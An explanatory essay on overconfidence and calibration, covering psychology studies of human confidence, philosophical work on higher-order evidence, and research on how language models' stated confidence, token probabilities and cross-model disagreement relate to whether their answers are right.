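Harvey (1997) objected that people who blame noise seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists set out to explain. If the noise comes from the judge's hand slipping as she marks the scale, her beliefs may be perfectly calibrated. But if her impressions of the questions are noisy, she has a reason to moderate her estimates. A judge who knew that she mixed up the two kinds of question one time in five would say 84% instead of 90% and 66% instead of 60%, and would then be calibrated.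 A judge who doesn't adjust is like the employer who takes the top candidate's rating at face value.

### Questions chosen to mislead

Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that the questions were at fault. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on a cue that has worked in the past, and their confidence matches how often it has worked. One such cue for the size of a German city is whether it has a football team in the top league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, when only one of a pair had such a team, that city was larger 91% of the time.

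A person who has learned this will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident. She'll be right about that often if someone draws the pairs at random. But quiz writers like surprising answers, so they tend to pick the exceptions. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that a general knowledge test is likely to include the question of whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, and unlikely to include the same question about Berlin and Rome.

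To test the idea, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in that size range and asked 80 students to compare every pair, which made 300 questions. The students also answered 50 general knowledge questions used in an earlier study.

| | General knowledge | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Accuracy | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Confidence minus accuracy (points) | 13.8 | −0.9 |
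| Accuracy of answers marked 100% | 72.4% | 90.8% |

With random pairs, the students' overconfidence disappeared on average, but they were still wrong about 9% of the time when they said they were certain. Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed such errors to faulty memory.

Griffin and Tversky replied that the city questions were easier, so the hard–easy effect could explain the result. Gigerenzer and colleagues had also picked out 50 city pairs that were as difficult as the general knowledge questions, and the overconfidence came back. They concluded that the cause was selection, not subject matter. But they had selected those pairs for their difficulty, so the result fits Griffin and Tversky's explanation equally well.

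Nine years later, Juslin and colleagues had enough studies to separate the two explanations. They compared 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from questions that researchers had drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the world's countries. Average confidence was 73% for both. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was nine points for the selected questions and one point for the random ones. When they compared only hard sets of equal difficulty, on which people got 65% right, overconfidence was ten points for selected questions and five for random ones.

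Difficulty therefore can't fully explain overconfidence. Selection can't either, since five points remained. Juslin and colleagues estimate that noise at the ends of the scale would account for two or three of those points.

They also looked for a study with random questions, an accuracy above 75% and a significant amount of overconfidence, and found none. They chose this range because noise can't easily produce overconfidence there. However, noise tends to make people look underconfident when accuracy is that high, so it could hide a small real bias. Finding no such study is therefore good evidence against a large general bias but weak evidence against a small one.

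Sieck (2007) cites Griffin and Tversky's experiment with American states as evidence that selection doesn't fully explain overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues answer that its participants got only 68%, 51% and 49% right on its three topics, and that overconfidence is expected at those levels anyway. That can explain the average overconfidence, but neither difficulty nor the ends of the scale can explain why people were more confident about education than about voter turnout, although the two topics were equally hard.

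### Rational people who are miscalibrated

Dorst argues that even perfect measurements and fair questions wouldn't settle whether overconfidence is irrational, because a rational person can be miscalibrated. In one of his examples, Georgie hasn't reasoned badly, but she is wrong about a lot of geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook.

Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and you are 60% confident in heads for each of 100 tosses. It lands heads 30 times. By psychologists' measure you were far too confident, but your confidence matched the coin's actual chance of heads, so you were just unlucky.

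Luck like that has odds of around one in a billion, so it can't explain why study after study finds overconfidence. Dorst's next example doesn't depend on such luck. An urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. You should again be 60% confident in heads on each toss, but you know in advance that you'll be miscalibrated, because either all ten tosses will land heads or none will.

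The tosses all have the same result, so ten of them contain no more information than one. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show more generally, in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, that for a set of similar events, someone who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes along expects to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. If she learns each outcome before making the next judgment, as a weather forecaster does, she should always expect to be calibrated. In the urn example, she would know the results of all the other tosses after seeing one.

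General knowledge tests seldom give feedback, and their questions are often connected. A person who wrongly believes that Germany's largest cities are all in the north will make the same mistake on many questions about which of two cities is larger. Kadane and Lichtenstein noted that earlier research hadn't tested for independence, but they guessed that its findings of widespread overconfidence were sound.

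Dorst also points out that sorting answers by how they turned out guarantees miscalibration. Even a perfectly rational person is overconfident in the answers she got wrong, because she had some confidence in them and none were right. Sorting tests into hard and easy by people's scores is a milder version of this. If someone repeats the urn game many times and calls the games with tails "hard" and those with heads "easy", a rational player is overconfident by 60 points on the hard games and underconfident by 40 on the easy ones, even though her confidence is exactly right over all the games.

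Dorst concludes that researchers should work out how far rational people would deviate from calibration on a given test, rather than assume they would be calibrated, and then check whether real people deviate further. This is a demanding standard because it requires a model of people's evidence, and researchers usually don't know what their subjects have read or been told.

A person who only wants to know whether to rely on an answer can ignore who is to blame for any overconfidence. Dorst accepts that calibration is an excellent guide to how wrong someone's past judgments were and how to improve on them. If Georgie is right 60% of the time when she is 90% confident, anyone who asks her for directions should treat her 90% as 60%, whether the fault is hers or the textbook's.

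### Evidence that is harder to explain away

People who think the bias is real can point to questions that ask for a range. According to Moore and Healy, overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate, seems more persistent than the other two kinds of overconfidence.

Noise affects ranges too. Suppose a person's uncertainty about a quantity follows a normal curve, and noise moves each end of her 90% range in or out by half a standard deviation, with equal probability. Moving an end inwards loses more probability than moving it outwards gains, because the curve is higher near the middle, so her ranges will contain the true value 86% of the time. In many studies the figure is around 50% or lower. To bring it down to 50%, the noise would have to move each end to the middle of the range half the time.

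Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the extra overconfidence people show when giving ranges to random variation in their judgments, which increases overconfidence more in this format than in others. They attribute a modest part to people starting from their best guess and not moving far enough from it. But if people's guesses vary so much, their ranges should be wide enough to allow for that.

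In an online reply to a reader, Dorst also questions these studies because most of them don't reward people for giving an honest range. Someone who says that the zip was invented between the year 1000 and today is sure to be right but tells nobody anything, so she may give a narrower range to be useful. Paying people to be right 90% of the time wouldn't help, because they could give nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. But this doubt doesn't apply to Moore and Healy's quizzes, where students gave a probability for every possible score instead of a range and were still overprecise.

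Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked their students, after every 50 questions, to estimate how many they had got right. These estimates can be compared with the students' confidence regardless of how many answers were actually right. On the general knowledge questions, their average confidence of 66.7% implied about 33 right answers out of 50, but their average estimate was about 25, and the true figure was about 26. On the city questions, their confidence implied about 35 right answers, which was almost exactly correct, but they estimated about 27.

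Gigerenzer and colleagues don't regard this as an error. They think a student judges a single answer by what she knows about German cities, and the total by how she has done on similar tests. They add that some statisticians apply probability only to long-run frequencies, so a percentage for a single answer can't conflict with a count. But for anyone who accepts probabilities for single answers, the expected number of right answers is the sum of those probabilities, even when the answers are connected as in the urn. In a second experiment, the researchers told 97 new students that X% of the answers they marked X% should be right, and the mismatch appeared again.

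The two judgments can't both have been reasonable at the same time, though a student might have changed her mind by the end of a block. This inconsistency is better evidence of faulty reasoning than a low score is, but the fault isn't always overconfidence. The students were too confident in their individual answers on the general knowledge questions, but they underestimated how many of the city questions they had answered correctly.

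Comparisons within the same set of questions, such as Oskamp's study of judges who read more and more about one man, also avoid most of the objections. The strongest evidence of faulty reasoning comes from findings like these, in which confidence changes with something that doesn't affect accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on a general knowledge quiz is much weaker evidence.

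### Learning that one is unreliable

Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of their students that most earlier studies had found that people systematically overestimate their knowledge. The warning made no detectable difference to the students' confidence. This kind of information is about how reliable someone's reasoning is, rather than about the question they are reasoning about. Philosophers call it *higher-order evidence* and have asked how a rational person should respond to it.

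Their best-known example, which goes back to Adam Elga, is a pilot who may be short of oxygen. She calculates from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. Her calculation is correct, and the gauge readings make it 99% probable that she has enough. She then learns that at her altitude there is a 50% chance that she has *hypoxia*, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the person noticing. Suppose that healthy pilots get 98% of such yes-or-no fuel questions right, and pilots with hypoxia get 60% right.

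The pilot learns nothing about her fuel level from the news about oxygen, but it seems reckless for her to fly on as if nothing had changed. She can't settle the matter by checking her calculation, because if she has hypoxia, she could make the same mistake twice and feel just as sure.

One view, *calibrationism*, is that the pilot's confidence should match her expected reliability. Roger White stated a simple version of the rule in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009). On this rule, a person should be as confident in her own conclusion as she would be in a reading from an instrument she expected to be equally reliable. The pilot's expected reliability is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%, so she should be 79% confident that she has enough fuel.

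She can follow this rule without admitting to any irrationality. A philosopher whom Marshall interviewed in *Disagreement* makes a similar point about *conciliationism*, the view that people should move towards the opinions of others who are equally well placed to judge. He thinks its basic motivation is doubt about one's reliability, not one's rationality.

An objection to White's rule is that it ignores whether the pilot reasoned well. Suppose a second pilot has the same gauge readings and the same news about oxygen, but makes a mistake and concludes that she doesn't have enough fuel. Under the rule, the first pilot should be 79% confident that there is enough, and the second should be 79% confident that there isn't. Yet they have the same evidence, and the second pilot's conclusion rests only on her mistake.

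Thomas Kelly, writing mainly about disagreement, argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that what a person should believe depends on all her evidence, including the evidence she began with. Someone who responded correctly to that original evidence may therefore be entitled to more confidence than someone who didn't. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio goes further in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014). She doubts that there is a good general account of how evidence about a person's reasoning could cancel the support that correct reasoning provides. A person might misapply any rule for when to set her reasoning aside, and she could have evidence that she has misapplied it. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, a pilot who ignores the warning may show a bad habit, even if she is justified this time, because ignoring such warnings usually leads to mistakes.

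In *Respecting All the Evidence* (2015), Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz tried to combine what is right in both views. They also use expected reliability, but apply it to the answer the evidence supports, whatever answer the person reached. On their view, both pilots should be 79% confident that there is enough fuel.

Miriam Schoenfield argued in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015) that neither version is satisfactory. White's version lets bad reasoning count in favour of a conclusion. The revised version avoids this but gives up much of what made calibrationism attractive. It requires the second pilot to be 79% confident in an answer she didn't reach, and she could identify that answer only by correctly doing the calculation she was told to distrust. If a rule can require that of her, it is unclear why it shouldn't require the full 99%.

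In a later paper, *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018), Schoenfield distinguishes the best plan to carry out from the best plan to make. A pilot who always managed to be 99% confident in the answer the gauges support would have a Brier score of about 0.01, which is close to perfect. But pilots who plan to do this will sometimes miscalculate. If they are 99% confident in whatever they conclude and are right 79% of the time, they will score 0.206. Pilots who plan to be 79% confident in whatever they conclude will score 0.166, which is better. Before takeoff, a pilot who knows she might get hypoxia should therefore plan to follow White's rule, even though on some flights she will then doubt a perfect calculation.

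This doesn't refute Kelly, who can reply that the best plan for a fallible person and the correct response to her evidence are different things. But the disagreement matters less to other people. An air traffic controller who hears the pilot's answer but can't see her gauges can't do the calculation himself, so he has only her expected reliability to go on. He should be 79% confident in whatever answer she gives.

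### Which past cases count

The 79% figure comes from other flights, and the pilot would get a different expected reliability from a different comparison group. She may have got 97% of her own fuel calculations right over her career, or pilots with hypoxia may still get 90% of sums this simple right. A narrower group resembles her situation more closely but contains fewer cases. For example, she may have made only two fuel calculations at this altitude.

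She could also choose a group that guarantees the result she wants. If she compares herself with pilots who calculated correctly, her reliability is 99% and the oxygen no longer matters. David Christensen has defended a principle that would rule out this choice. Under this principle, people assessing how far to trust their own judgment against someone else's shouldn't rely on the reasoning in dispute. But the principle doesn't determine which of the remaining groups she should use.

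The warning that Gigerenzer and colleagues gave their students shows why the choice matters, because it was based on studies that mostly used selected questions. A student who lowered her confidence by ten points on every question would have been better calibrated on the general knowledge questions but underconfident on the random city pairs, where the students were not overconfident on average. Feedback from the test itself is more relevant than a general warning. Sieck describes a study in which Arkes and colleagues told people how they had done on a few especially tough questions at the start of a test, which reduced their overconfidence on the rest.

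Even a person's own record can mislead her if someone starts choosing the questions differently. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a wine taster, O, whose friend K gives him a bottle if he can guess where the grapes grew. K sometimes picks an atypical wine to test him, so O learns to expect fewer right answers than the taste alone suggests. If K starts buying a representative sample of French reds without telling him, O's record will make him underconfident, even though his skill hasn't changed.

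## What a language model's stated confidence measures

To get a confidence figure from a language model, people commonly look at the probabilities it computes as it writes, ask it for a percentage, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answer stays the same. These methods can give very different figures for the same answer, and none of them directly measures how likely the answer is to be right.

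### One question, three figures

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew, and to give just the day and month. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The *token probability* of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the answer is 3 July, written "03-07", and the model gave "03" a probability of 10% and then, after "03-", gave "07" a probability of 20%. The token probability of 3 July would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, which is less than 2 percentage points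 above the 1 in 365 chance of a blind guess.

*Verbal confidence* is the figure, such as "90%", that the model writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be correct. The model produces this figure one token at a time, just as it produced the date, and nothing in the process forces the 90% to match the 2%.

*Agreement* is how often the same answer comes back when someone repeats the question. Here three attempts gave three different dates, so there was no agreement at all. (The dates are real, but the 2% and the 90% are made up for the example.)

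Token probability and agreement between repeated answers are closely related. If 3 July has a token probability of 2%, the model will give that date in about two of every 100 attempts. But token probability applies to an exact string of text, so the date's probability is split between "3 July" and "July 3rd". Someone counting repeated answers can treat both as the same answer.

Token probability and agreement across repeated answers also differ when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael and colleagues point out that once the written reasoning names option C as the answer, the letter C gets a very high token probability, even if the reasoning was poor. Asking again makes the model reason from scratch, so disagreement among its answers can still reveal a lucky or careless argument.

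### Repeating the same mistake

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree would have exposed the birthday answers as guesses, but this check fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes two questions, one on a subject common in a model's training data and one on a rare subject. If the model gives five matching answers to each, a measure based on agreement puts the uncertainty at zero for both, even if all five answers on the rare subject are wrong. People have the same problem when everything they think of about Australia points to Sydney as the capital.

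Kimia Hamidieh, a graduate student at MIT, suggests asking a different model. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, she gives the example of ChatGPT repeating one answer over and over while Claude or Gemini gives another. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a measurement, which they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. A program rates how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compute three quantities:

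- self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among one model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between that model's answers and other models' answers
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

If a model gives 3 July every time, its self-disagreement is 0. If four other models each give a date other than 3 July, and different dates count as having no similarity, the total uncertainty is 1, all of it from cross-model disagreement. If the other models also give 3 July, all three quantities are 0.

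The researchers tested this on ten tasks with five small models from different companies. For a fair comparison, they used ten answers in each case, either ten from one model or two from each of the five. Averaged over the models, total uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than self-disagreement did on every task. Even among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

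The gains were modest on larger models. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o's discrimination rose from 0.59 to 0.70 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.53 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. On HotpotQA, after discarding the 20% of answers with the highest total uncertainty, 69.2% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 66.2% when using self-disagreement alone. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, total uncertainty did slightly worse than self-disagreement, with 73.0% of the remaining answers correct instead of 75.0%.

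Cross-model disagreement works best when right answers look alike and wrong answers differ, as in translation and factual questions. It is less suited to summaries, because two models can write different summaries that are both good. Hamidieh and colleagues explain the small gains on TruthfulQA similarly, but the method would also miss errors there if the models had all learned the same myth, since they would agree on it. The researchers acknowledge that errors can go undetected when models have similar training data.

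The result is also a score for ranking answers, not a probability. A total uncertainty of 0.3 doesn't mean an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Someone would need a record of outcomes to find out how often answers with that score are right.

### Confidence and commitment

Verbal confidence needs only one model and no access to its internal probabilities, so it is often the only figure a user can get. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what it tracks. Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, borrowed the design from experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then decides whether to wait for the reward or give up and start again. With a language model it goes like this:

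1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate exchange, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. It gives a number from 0 to 100 or picks one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
3. In another exchange, it sees the question and answer again and chooses either to commit, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain, which sends "I don't know".

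The first two steps don't mention the choice in the third, so Kumaran could take a confidence figure from before the decision and test how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model committed to from answers it withheld. He used the same discrimination measure for both and called the difference between the two scores the *decision–truth gap*.

Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, which gives eight combinations of model and question set.

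| | Discrimination between right and wrong answers | Median decision–truth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |
| Verbal confidence, labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Verbal confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |

Token probability predicted the model's decisions about as well as it predicted whether the answers were right. Verbal confidence predicted the decisions much better than it predicted the facts. (The last row's median leaves out one combination, in which Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions, so the figure could hardly separate anything.)

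A gap like this doesn't prove that verbal confidence isn't an estimate of correctness, because even an ideal estimate would show one. If a model's percentages were perfectly calibrated and it abstained whenever the figure was below 50%, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, because the cutoff alone determines them. But its confidence couldn't predict correctness perfectly, because some of the answers it held at 60% would be wrong.

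Kumaran subtracted from verbal confidence whatever token probability could predict. He argued that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. But the remainder of the label ratings still separated commitments from abstentions, with a median of 0.64. It separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. When he instead subtracted from token probability whatever verbal confidence could predict, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision to commit or abstain (0.63).

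Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. His test doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. The model might misjudge its chances in some regular way, for instance by giving high ratings to any answer about a famous person. That mistake would raise its verbal confidence and make it commit more often without making it right more often, and so leave the same kind of remainder. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence. Under either explanation, a stated "90%" is better evidence that the model would stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

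A model's stated confidence is still some evidence of correctness. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and in every combination the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

The pattern also appeared in four models that reason in writing before they answer, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their verbal confidence had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. But the comparison with token probability is weak for these models, for the reason Michael and colleagues gave. Kumaran tried to avoid this problem in some tests by reading the probabilities just before the written reasoning ended. Even so, verbal confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations with both measures.

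### Evidence from inside the model

Kumaran also recorded the *activations* of Gemma 4, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. He recorded them just after the model answered, before it was asked to commit or abstain. He then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the activations whether the model would commit or abstain and whether its answer was right. The probe for the decision reached 0.94, and the probe for correctness reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal appeared after the answer.

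The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence than it looks. The model makes the decision, so its activations could in principle determine it completely. But whether an answer is right depends on facts that may never have been in the training data, and no probe can recover those. The stronger evidence is that the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations. If the model decided whether to commit purely by estimating correctness, we would expect those patterns to overlap.

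He then took the average activations for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence, subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest, and removed the part of the difference that was associated with token probability. Adding the remaining pattern to Gemma 4's activations to lower its confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained to begin with. The token-probability pattern also shifted its decisions, so whether the model commits to an answer doesn't depend on verbal confidence alone.

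Kumaran ran this intervention only in Gemma 4, because the two patterns overlapped too much to separate in the older Gemma 3. Most of the questions were multiple choice. Both prompts presented the answer as the model's own, which may raise the model's confidence. The standard prompt for the decision also included wording that encouraged caution, but the gap remained when he removed it. He did not identify what in the models' training causes the gap.

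### Confidence that doesn't follow difficulty

Michael and colleagues measured calibration, rather than discrimination as Kumaran did. Their 11 models, all from 2024 and 2025, were overconfident by 9 points on average, but the direction of the error depended on the questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, both of which were easy for the models. The models were also overconfident on HaluEval, but that set doesn't measure confidence in a model's own answers, because the models judged answers that the researchers supplied, half of them false.

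These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty. LifeEval, the researchers' task of guessing someone's age at death, changes only the difficulty, by requiring the guess to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The models averaged 34.2% confidence for the one-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. The researchers took the true probabilities from life tables, not from a sample of outcomes, so chance variation in the scores can't have produced this hard–easy effect.

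Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval averages | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that the guess was within range | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
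| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Confidence figures that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The two groups guessed almost equally well, and both came close to the best possible result, 56.8%. They differed in how well they judged their guesses. The fifth row would be 0 if confidence fell exactly as much as the true probability did, and 1 if it didn't change at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. On average, it was about 80% confident, while the true probability was 53%, and its confidence barely changed whether its guess had to be within one year or 20. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.05.

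All the models wrote out some reasoning in this test, and the reasoning models were mostly newer or larger than the chat models, so the table can't show that reasoning caused the difference between them. The life tables may also have been in the training data.

Michael and colleagues compared verbal confidence with token probability for three of the chat models and found the two about equally well calibrated, with verbal confidence often slightly better. This seems to contradict Kumaran, but he measured discrimination in models that answered without reasoning, while their study measured calibration after written reasoning had already pushed the token probabilities up. Token probability is therefore most useful as a guide to correctness when the model answers at once.

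### How training affects confidence

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. The model's penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take a large group of places in the text where only two tokens are possible, and where the model gives its favourite 90% but is right 70% of the time. Its average penalty is

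−0.7 × ln 0.9 − 0.3 × ln 0.1 = 0.76

If the model gave its favourite answer a probability of 70%, the penalty would be 0.61. As with the Brier score, the model minimises its penalty by matching the true frequency, and training adjusts it in that direction. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that a model with a systematic error of this kind could reduce its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities, so a well-trained model should have little of that error left.

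A model that is calibrated at this stage can still write falsehoods. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, a calibrated model might spread its probability over all 365 dates. Each date then has a suitably low token probability, but the program still draws one, and it will almost always be wrong. The answer "03-07" looks as definite as a birthday the model has seen many times. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

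*Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Charts OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before post-training and less so after reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes this change as a trade in which developers reduce false statements but lose some calibration. The charts cover only one old model's token probabilities, so they are weak evidence about the percentages that newer models give when asked.

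Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, partly blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nearly all of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would therefore average 0.1 points by guessing and get none by saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Tuning models to score well on such tests trains them to guess.

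One proposal is to tell the model in advance that a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so the birthday guess would have a negative expected score.

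This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it explains less well why they claim 90% confidence when they do answer. A test that marks only the answer gives a correct guess the same point whether the model labels it "10% sure" or "certain", so inflated percentages need another explanation. One possible cause is the preferences of the people whose ratings developers use in post-training. Michael and colleagues suggest that if users prefer an assured tone, training on their ratings could teach a model to report more confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) goes further, stating that such training rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Neither tested this directly. Developers can also reward calibration during training, so the effect isn't inevitable.

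### Whether longer reasoning helps

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges its answers better when it reasons for longer, as the LifeEval results might suggest. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics on personality, health and jobs, and varied each model's reasoning effort between low, medium and high where the model allowed it. For comparison, two more models answered without extended reasoning. For each estimate, the models also gave a range that was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

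The models' ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort. More effort made the ranges wider but didn't significantly change how often they contained the truth. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 42.6% of the time, compared with only 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The effort comparison has a flaw that favours low effort. At low effort, Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions, and DeepSeek's reasoning model gave none to 88.8%, mostly because it used up its allowance before it reached an answer. The questions they did answer at low effort were probably easier, while at high effort both answered every question. GPT-5.2 answered most questions at every effort level, and its typical error fell from 71% to 39% between low and medium effort, then barely changed.

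The 9% to 44% figures may also overstate the problem. One of the researchers' sample questions asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey report, such an interval accounts only for random sampling error, which is about four points either side for a figure of 40% from 500 respondents. A model that had learned to imitate survey reports might give a range that narrow, when the researchers wanted one wide enough to cover everything the model didn't know. People also give ranges that are much too narrow, so the format is a hard test for anyone.

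Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the error afterwards with a method called *conformal prediction*. They took 30% of the answers and measured how far each estimate was from the truth, in units of the width of its stated range. If a model estimates 40 with a range from 35 to 45, and the truth is 60, it has missed by two widths. They then found the number of widths that would have covered about 95% of these misses and used it to set the ranges for the remaining questions. If that number is three, the range from 35 to 45 becomes 10 to 70. The new ranges contained the truth close to 95% of the time in most cases, though a range of 60 points may be too wide to be useful.

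Two studies cited by Hobor and colleagues also disagree about the effect of reasoning. Lacombe and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. Marzoev and colleagues tested six leading models and found that changes in reasoning effort made little difference. In Kumaran's experiments, the decision–truth gap was about the same size for models with and without written reasoning.

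The results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Michael and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models, while Hobor and colleagues varied the reasoning effort within one model. Both sets of results could be right if reasoning models are better calibrated because of their training or size, and reasoning for longer adds little. Nobody has yet shown that this is the explanation. For now, the length of a model's reasoning is a poor reason to trust the percentage it states at the end.

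### Forecasts that were too cautious

Models can also give too little weight to their own analysis. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes forecasts by a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 and tested by his company, FutureSearch. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The system's analysis cited the 1.1 million votes in the primary and the historical tendency of general elections to draw 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. Its output then described this ratio as unstable and put the probability at 25%, but more than two million people voted.

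In another case, the system described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution, cited the right precedent, and gave it an 8% chance. The Council adopted one by that route. Schwarz suspects that training against overconfidence may discourage models from stating strong conclusions even when they have good grounds for them.

The examples don't show that the system was underconfident on average. They come from a review of its 130 worst forecasts, and Schwarz calls them rare. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see 8% of its 8% forecasts come true, and those will be among its worst scores. The voting estimate was also only 3% above the threshold, so it supported a probability a little over one half, not near certainty. Another of his cases is an overconfident forecast, which gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end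 of the year. The peso lost about 5%.

LifeEval offers better evidence of underconfidence, because it compares the average confidence on a whole class of questions with a known probability. Schwarz's cases show that a model's written analysis and its final percentage can conflict, which an average can't show. He advises reading the analysis when they do, since it is sometimes better than the percentage.

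## How people judge the reliability of an answer they are given

A person who gets an answer from a colleague or a chatbot rarely has a record of how often that source has been right. She has to judge how far to trust the answer by its content and how it is delivered.

How sure someone sounds can be a good guide to whether they are right. Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time, and sounds sure of 80% of her right answers but only 40% of her wrong ones. In 100 answers, she will sound sure of 56 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so an answer she sounds sure of has an 82% chance of being right. An answer she hesitates over has a 44% chance. If she sounded equally sure of everything, her tone would carry no information, and a listener should be 70% confident in every answer.

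A cue helps only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones, and some cues that meet this condition in people don't meet it in language models. People who know little about a subject usually struggle to talk about it smoothly, so their fluency is some evidence of knowledge, but a language model writes just as smoothly about a birthday that never appeared in its training text. People answer faster when everything they recall supports the same answer, whereas a chatbot's speed depends mostly on how much text it produces and how busy its servers are. A long explanation takes a person effort and some knowledge, but a chatbot can produce one easily.

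An exact figure can mislead too, because it suggests that somebody counted. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. When asked on 4 August how many migrants reached Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini answered 12,210. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news story about the report, Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

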